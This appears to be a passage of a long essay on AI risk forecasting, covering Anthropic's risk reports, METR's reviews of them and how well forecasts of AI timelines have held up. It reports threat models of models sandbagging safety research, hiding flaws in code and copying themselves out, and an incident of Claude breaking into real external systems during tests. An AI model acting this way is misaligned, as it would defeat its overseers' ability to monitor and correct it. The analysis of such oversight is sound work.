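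The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, was written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by 30 countries. The report said that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. It didn't say which group was right. It was more specific about computation, projecting that the largest training runs of 2030 might use 10,000 times as much as those of 2023. It relied heavily on Epoch AI for such trends, so work that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund reached governments.

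The second edition, from February 2026, says progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. At about the same time, the OECD published a forecasting paper with four scenarios, from a stall to rapid acceleration. The fastest scenario in each document resembles Davidson's feedback loop, but without the probabilities he assigned.

Officials can be more precise without giving exact probabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks up to 2027, used a scale on which "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. With a fixed scale and a deadline, people can later check whether the events happened about as often as the words implied. An international panel would find this harder, because its members disagree and many governments have to accept the text. A list of opinions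 records such disagreement honestly, but readers must decide how much weight to give each one.

### How Anthropic came to publish risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

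Karnofsky had argued for "if-then commitments" of this kind before he went to work at Anthropic. There, he and three colleagues wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the work people gave them. It concluded that the risk of such behaviour contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky then led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026 and which made risk reports a regular duty. Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy's research programme, therefore had a direct part in creating the company risk report. His family also has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei.

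Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It also admitted that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, it has to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund welcomed the extra openness but warned that the company would be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if Anthropic has heavily redacted a report on a model that meets a very high bar for capability. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one.

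### What the company has to argue

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. In a section on each of four threats, staff describe how the harm could come about, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, and then judge the remaining risk. They are supposed to judge both the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already create and the risk if every company behaved as Anthropic does.

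| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The summary gives no percentages for the risks, so readers can't repeat the test with their own values. Someone who wouldn't tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept 5% might both find "low" reassuring.

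In the section on sabotage, staff gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This threshold is relative, and Anthropic gave no starting likelihood in that passage. An increase of half would add 2.5 percentage points to Carlsmith's original 5%, but only 0.5 to the superforecasters' 1%.

### How the August report breaks down misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and describes the situation on 15 July. Its longest argument concerns misalignment in Mythos 5 and in a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. Staff listed eight ways a model could lead to catastrophe, such as by holding back effort on safety research, hiding flaws in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to outside computers. They then separated misalignment they already knew about from two kinds they might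 have missed. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in almost every situation, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in certain ones.

For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the chance that safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
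|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Included in the previous column | Low |

This is sequence thinking in the style of Carlsmith's six premises, except that the factors are rated in words instead of numbers. Ratings like "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied, so the overall rating is a judgement about the whole argument. The breakdown still shows critics which claims to examine. For example, Anthropic relied much more on pervasive misalignment being absent than on being able to contain it.

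Much of the argument that the safeguards are effective depends on four claims all being true: a misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, many of its attempts would take place where Anthropic was watching, staff would notice at least one, and they would then act in time. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. Anthropic therefore needs high confidence in every claim, because each one added makes safety look less likely, whereas adding claims to Carlsmith's argument made disaster look less likely.

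Several of the ratings also depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence. If that is true, a clean record is good evidence of safety. For example, if monitoring would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds of misalignment to a tenth of what they were, compared with half if monitoring would catch it only 50% of the time. A mistake in this first claim would therefore weaken most of the report's other claims.

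Anthropic had recently learned that its searches could miss incidents. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but the testing partner's setup had connected it to the internet by mistake. Staff had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

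The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic had therefore rated the risk from that model without knowing about the break-in. The incident is a reason to give less weight to the absence of other known incidents, though it doesn't show that Claude had hidden aims.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low" in August, up from "very low but not negligible" in February. It also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either if it only wanted to look safe.

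### METR's reviews

The outside evaluator was METR, a non-profit that studies how dangerous AI systems are. Its staff had read unredacted drafts of the pilot report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic had written in February about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, as in Davidson's takeoff model. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's "very low" risk rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its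 own tests and because nobody had reported that the model had automated a key field.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the August argument on misalignment. They tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards or in the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

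An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities stops applying as models improve. Anthropic had released newer models by the time METR published this review on 20 October. The review was also fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic removed nothing and that they hadn't changed any conclusions.

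METR had much more access when it examined automated research again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence is hard for anyone else to assess because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

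### Compared with the reviews of 2021

Carlsmith's reviewers read the same text as everyone else and gave their own probability for each premise, so readers could see where they disagreed. METR's staff gave no numbers of their own, so readers cannot tell whether by "low" they mean the same level of risk as Anthropic does, or one ten times higher.

METR's staff could, however, check facts. They could find a miscounted answer, and the fourth hacking incident came to light because Anthropic was gathering material for them. Carlsmith's reviewers could do little except weigh arguments, because most of his premises concerned systems that didn't exist yet. For a claim about existing systems, checking the facts is more useful than getting another philosopher's estimate of its probability.

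The value of an external review depends on how independent the reviewer is. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges points out that METR shares a building with some employees of AI companies, that it discloses strong social ties to others, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some of METR's staff. METR had also suggested wording for the kind of if-then commitments that Anthropic's policy once contained. These ties haven't stopped METR from publishing damaging criticism, so Gyges goes too far in dismissing the reviews. But a reviewer who can lose access has a reason to be careful about the final verdict, and in each of these reviews METR criticised the evidence but accepted the conclusion.

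### When the author has a stake in the answer

Open Philanthropy had some incentive to find AI dangerous, whereas Anthropic has mostly the opposite incentive. A "high" risk rating would encourage regulators to intervene and customers to leave. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the company had also filed for a stock market listing by late October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against bioweapons. The list shows that profit doesn't decide everything at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether staff chose the right risk rating.

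Commercial interest also affects what readers see. Carlsmith had no trade secrets, so sceptics could challenge any step of his argument. Anthropic removed passages even from the pilot report, partly because they were commercially sensitive. The redactions are most troublesome where a claim depends on private data about the pace of Anthropic's research.

Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the companies' claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she asked outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge it for themselves. She added that outside scientists would probably balance speed and safety differently from company employees, because they gain less from moving fast but would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else.

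METR has also written a risk report itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the danger of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

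## 2022 to 2026: how accurate the forecasts have been

Open Philanthropy's staff gave numerical forecasts, and by late 2026 people could compare some of them with what had happened. By contrast, nobody can prove a company wrong for calling a risk "low", because the word fits almost any outcome.

### What can be scored

Forecasts about the inputs to AI are the easiest to check. Cotra and Davidson estimated how quickly spending would grow and how quickly computation per dollar and algorithms would improve, and researchers now have several years of data on all three. Forecasts of test scores or revenue a year or two ahead are also easy to check because they have a date and a clear outcome.

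A median date for transformative AI can't be scored yet. Cotra's 2020 forecast allowed for arrival in 2035 or after 2050, and the eventual outcome will be only one data point. Carlsmith's 5% estimate of a catastrophe by 2070 is even harder to score. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, he will score almost as well as someone who said 0.1%, and if there is one, the result will come too late to be useful.

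The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

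Exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest (best) when q equals p. But the result of one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who correctly gives 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one of them to happen.

### How the authors changed their minds

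In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had begun to picture a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and now thought that training over short horizons might be enough. She also allowed for AI attracting investment and speeding up research before it became transformative, as Davidson's model does. She wrote that these changes came mostly from thinking and talking with people rather than from events. She didn't simply raise her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be the largest error.

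In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AI better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She expects such AI to need perhaps another year or two before it can run the factories that make its own chips and robots. Her 2020 forecast was for transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on economic growth, so the two forecasts are not exactly comparable. Even so, her timeline is now well over a decade earlier.

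Karnofsky's forecast changed at least as much. In December 2025 he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he now put the probability of transformative AI at more than 50% "by 2031 or so". In 2021 he had put it at at least 10% by 2036 and had said he would struggle to understand anyone who put it above 50%. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, and his new deadline was also five years earlier.

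He accepted that his earlier view might count as bad forecasting, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he knew of very few people who had contradicted him with comparably specific forecasts that now looked better, though he said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an exchange between them. He also argued that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. This is a fair defence of the foundation's decisions, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

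Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because they could make that change immediately. Several revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that a forecaster has been reacting too slowly. But Cotra and Karnofsky made only a few large revisions, and they talk to many of the same people. Other forecasters have moved in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, many experts grew sceptical of short timelines during 2025, then suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

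### Which inputs were wrong

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander used that work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) to explain why Cotra's date was so late. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation but far too low on algorithmic progress. They had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it had improved by about 200%. Altogether, they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

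Small differences in a yearly rate matter a great deal over decades. Alexander described the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cross it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

- At 3.6 times a year, it takes 12/0.556, or about 22 years.
- At 10.7 times a year, it takes 12/1.029, or about 12 years.

Starting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms raises the first rate from 3.6 to about 8.3 and shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, so that estimate accounts for most of the gap between the two dates.

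Crox himself compared the data only with Davidson's model, not Cotra's, and put yearly growth in effective compute at about 2.5-fold in the model and 12-fold in the data. Twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the model's rate and 11 years at the rate in the data, so the error looks even larger than in Alexander's version. The choice of years may explain part of the difference. Cotra expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and her trends from 2025 onwards combine to give growth of only about 2.6-fold a year for the medium-horizon anchor.

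Her spending forecast deserves only limited praise for the same reason. She was close on the size of the largest training run in 2025, but she expected spending to double every two years after that (about 41% growth a year), whereas Epoch AI's data show it growing 2.6-fold a year. If that continues for long, she will have been badly wrong about spending too.

Superforecasters estimated some of the same inputs in 2022. The table gives their medians beside Cotra's assumptions. Crox took the last column from Epoch AI's estimates.

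| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run around 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | 32% | 18% | 35% to 60% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 22% to 41% | 54% | about 200% |

The superforecasters were skilled generalists with two more years of data than Cotra. She was still much closer on spending and somewhat closer on hardware, which is modest evidence that her detailed work on budgets and hardware was worthwhile. The superforecasters were slightly closer on algorithms, where she had done little work.

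Cotra wrote in the draft that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source, the study of image recognition, implied a gain of 68% a year, which she adjusted downwards. Without this adjustment, Alexander's total would rise to about 4.7-fold a year and the wait would fall from 22 years to 18. Relying on image recognition added about another five years to the wait.

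Alexander thinks the study misled her because it used an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard algorithmic progress is to measure. Crox listed several problems with Epoch AI's estimate, including a lack of data and the difficulty of separating better algorithms from better training data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the estimate some independent support. It puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, based on how the length of tasks that Llama and Qwen models can complete rises with training computation. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore unlikely to be wrong by enough to make the 30% figure correct.

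### How much of the late date this explains

Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the new trends alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also had to lower the amount of computation the model assumes AGI requires.

Crox re-estimated the compute requirement from what AI could already do. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about a million times more effective compute. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated their effective compute and extrapolated along the model's curve, which reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². With this change alone, the model gives 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, and Crox's average over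 several scenarios was 2030.

The 2.5% figure is much less certain than the trends. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, based on tests of software engineering and interviews with researchers, and called this change the more debatable of the two. Better data therefore explain about half of the move to 2030, and the rest depends on a new judgement that nobody has scored.

The choice of anchor mattered less than one would expect from the debate over it. Alexander reported that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. Faster growth also brings the dates from the other anchors closer together. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that growth of 10.7 times a year covers in less than seven years. With Cotra's own trends, the two dates were nearly three decades apart.

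### Whether the ranges were too narrow

A forecaster can have a median that is 20 years too late and still be well calibrated if the range was wide enough. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date forecasters held in February 2026. If those forecasters are right, the outcome will fall in the earliest tenth of the model's range. That happens to a perfectly calibrated forecaster one time in ten, so it would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this comparison judges one forecast by another, and the newer dates may be too early.

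The way the model handled uncertainty is better evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research argued that it was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra was extremely unsure how much computation would be enough, with anchors running from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but she treated the speed of progress towards that amount as almost known. Even if AGI were known to be exactly twelve orders of magnitude away, growth in effective compute of 2.5-fold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year would give dates from 2032 to 2050. Including that uncertainty would have given much more weight to early dates, as well as to late ones.

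Some readers changed the rates in Cotra's spreadsheet to see what different rates would imply, but this didn't widen the published forecast. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. Its author had once declined to forecast the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead, because no number would have helped anyone make a decision. The objection has some force, since many people repeated the 2050 date without the caveats. But Crox and Alexander could find the error only because Cotra had published every input.

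In January 2026 Cotra forecast how long the software tasks that AI could complete about half the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. The record at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to a median of 24, with a 60% range from about 15 to 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours by December.

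This is weak evidence that her range was too narrow. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, and she doubted that METR could build new ones quickly enough to measure the result. Twelve hours was also below her whole range, and she changed her mind because so little of the year had passed.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on difficult tests.

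| Test | Probability superforecasters gave the result | Probability experts gave the result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate on every test. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so it is safer to count the results as one or two surprises than as four. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 3 in 100,000, but that would be the chance of all four results only if they were independent.

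The forecasters expected clean energy to advance faster than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though even the medians didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. These results support combining separate judgements, which is part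 of cluster thinking, and Cotra's use of trends, as long as the trends come from the right data.

Open Philanthropy had hoped to learn something about AI risk from superforecasters, who gave much lower probabilities than Carlsmith for the last steps of his argument. Their poor forecasts of AI test results are a reason to trust them less on the pace of AI progress, but not to adopt higher estimates of catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

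### Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Yudkowsky has mostly avoided giving dates, but a commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* collected two. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which implies late 2028. The commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from these, but admitted that both were partly jokes.

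On that reading, the commenter judged that Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter gave about a 55% chance of arrival by 2037, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky objected that he had really told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false and that, if he had to name a direction, her date was too late. He was probably right about the direction, but nobody can calculate a Brier score from it.

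In a public exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI meeting the Olympiad challenge by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped Cotra's report, put the chance of gold at about 8%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.71 or better for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Yudkowsky therefore did better on this one question, though both had expected the opposite result.

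Kokotajlo has a more detailed record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that he thinks has held up pretty well, and many readers agree. He also used Cotra's spreadsheet to get a median of about 2030, which now looks much better than hers. But he is famous partly because his forecasts did well, and with many people guessing in 2021, some were bound to look impressive later. The date in the title of *AI 2027* may prove too early. At the end of 2025 his group moved its forecasts later, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved them slightly earlier.

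### Todd's review of 18 months

The broadest recent comparison is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18.

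Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. He also faulted his own forecasting. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Yet he had predicted that models would score 32% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

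This is good evidence about the direction of recent errors but weaker evidence about who forecasts well, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate during 18 months of rapid progress. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to make bold predictions, and they would probably have kept making them even if AI had stalled.

Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers in a survey with scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and about 13 too low on a test of using a computer. Cotra answered the same survey and overestimated scores on almost every test. Her large error was underestimating the leading companies' revenue. She predicted about $17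 billion, and the figure was about $30.5 billion, although the survey may have given her too low a starting point. People who had followed AI closely therefore did not always underestimate its progress, at least when forecasting a year ahead.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants

Open Philanthropy has a larger record of forecasts on more ordinary questions. Staff who investigate a grant often state how likely it is to achieve something, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. In 2022 the foundation published results for 743 of these forecasts. They were fairly well calibrated, but their average Brier score was 0.217, not far below the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50% every time. Staff had roughly the right level of confidence overall but only a limited ability to tell which grants would succeed.

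The record also has weaknesses. The people who made the forecasts usually scored them too, and the scored forecasts weren't a random sample. Most were about familiar organisations and covered a few years. The foundation did test its own judgement, which few funders do in public, but these forecasts are weak evidence of how well its researchers could predict when a technology that didn't yet exist would arrive.

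An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that participants in a forecasting tournament on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI tests, even though the tournament offered cash prizes. The superforecasters and experts made the same error in 2022.

No study has put the same questions to people who write long reports and people who write essays, and then scored both. The closest comparison is between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts about the Olympiad, which is a single data point. Cotra's inputs were more accurate than the superforecasters' on spending and hardware, but superforecasters aren't essayists, and she was further off on the input that mattered most. The available scores therefore can't show that writing reports made anyone better calibrated, though they do show that publishing a model lets other people find out which number was wrong and how many years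 it shifted the forecast.

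## Did the reports improve reasoning or only its tone?

Publishing a model lets readers find a wrong number in it, but can also make that number more convincing. Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy's reports did far more to persuade people than to inform them. He had been saying this in private and felt guilty that nobody could answer back, so on 20 December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and asked readers to show he was wrong.

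### The charge

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected AI much too late and put the chance of disaster much too low, citing Cotra's median of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5%. He claimed that these beliefs had determined funding and displaced sounder views. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect its own funding to depend on that view.

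He said he would change his mind only if strong evidence showed that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10% had real power over large grants, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff had been free to disagree would not be enough.

The foundation's published 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 didn't satisfy him either. He compared it to a ship that has hit an iceberg. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and just as a few people start to listen, a man in an expensive suit announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. The complaint is about tone as well as numbers, since the suit makes the man seem more trustworthy than the passenger who is right.

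Some readers thought it was too early to call the numbers bad. Titotal, the blogger who had criticised the timelines in *AI 2027*, pointed out that neither AGI nor a disaster had happened yet. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, noted that Cotra had forecast AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, and said his own median date for that was still about 2045. If he is right, her date was only five years too late, though Cotra now expects AI much sooner than she did.

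### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepted that his dates might be bad forecasts, but he denied that this made his decisions bad. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk without a full forecast of its price. He had looked for grants that would be useful whether AI came early or late, and a 10% chance that it would come by 2036 was enough to make the work urgent.

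He also thought that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted the foundation to fund alignment research more aggressively and do less on policy. Some treated the amount of money given away as a goal in itself, which he would reject even if AGI were a year away.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who judges a funder only by its forecasts. But Karnofsky was judging his own decisions, and nobody can observe how the grants he turned down would have worked out. The foundation had also spent years studying AI timelines because it thought the answer could change how it divided its money, so it can't easily claim that the date hardly mattered.

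In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Readers quoted this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% was outside that range, although he had raised it to more than 10% by then. Yudkowsky thought the statement was no more useful than the man in the suit, and suspected that "takeover" might include some good outcomes.

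### Whether grants followed the published numbers

Rohin Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with part of the charge. He thought that if one had to assign beliefs to the foundation in about 2020, a median of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be fair. But he didn't think the foundation had tried to promote these beliefs, or that they had made much difference to its grants for technical research. People can do more about AI that arrives soon or is especially dangerous, so they tend to plan for those cases even if they think them unlikely.

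Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research had the impression that most of the foundation's money for AI safety went to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky named. He wrote that staff who had planned only for late, fairly safe AI would have made very different grants. He also remembered thinking that Carlsmith's low estimate was silly, and believed that most of the staff who worked on AI grants had higher estimates.

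Only part of this is documented. Karnofsky stated publicly in 2016 that AI would have been a lower priority without a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The rest depends on the memories of people close to the foundation. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims, and nobody in the discussion listed grants by the AI timeline each was based on.

The argument about planning for early AI also depends on a large difference in usefulness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within 20 years, and that a grant helps only if its assumption about the date is correct. A grant aimed at early AI is then the better choice only if it would do more than nine times as much good, if AI came early, as a grant aimed at later AI would do if AI came later. If the chance is 30%, the factor falls to about 2.3, and at 50% any advantage is enough. The published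 probability could therefore have affected how a lot of money was spent, unless staff thought early AI was far easier to prepare for.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He argued that a funder who tells researchers that AI is probably decades away attracts people who agree and teaches the others what to write. His example was Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, where in his view the prizes had all gone to arguments for later dates or lower risk. Some winning entries fit this description. The interest-rate argument pointed to later dates, and Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* complained that the foundation seemed to be losing its sense of urgency at the worst possible time. But the contest had rewarded challenges to the foundation's views, so the prizes are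 poor evidence of what staff believed.

Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters had told the foundation what it wanted to hear. A reader replied that people trying to please the foundation would not have erred so far below Cotra's figures. The superforecasters expected even the largest training run of 2050 to cost only $300 million, well below the figure she had given for 2025. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might secretly have wanted them to disagree with her by predicting later dates. That would make his theory hard to test, because both agreement and disagreement would count as flattery. He conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

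### Earlier dates that people kept private

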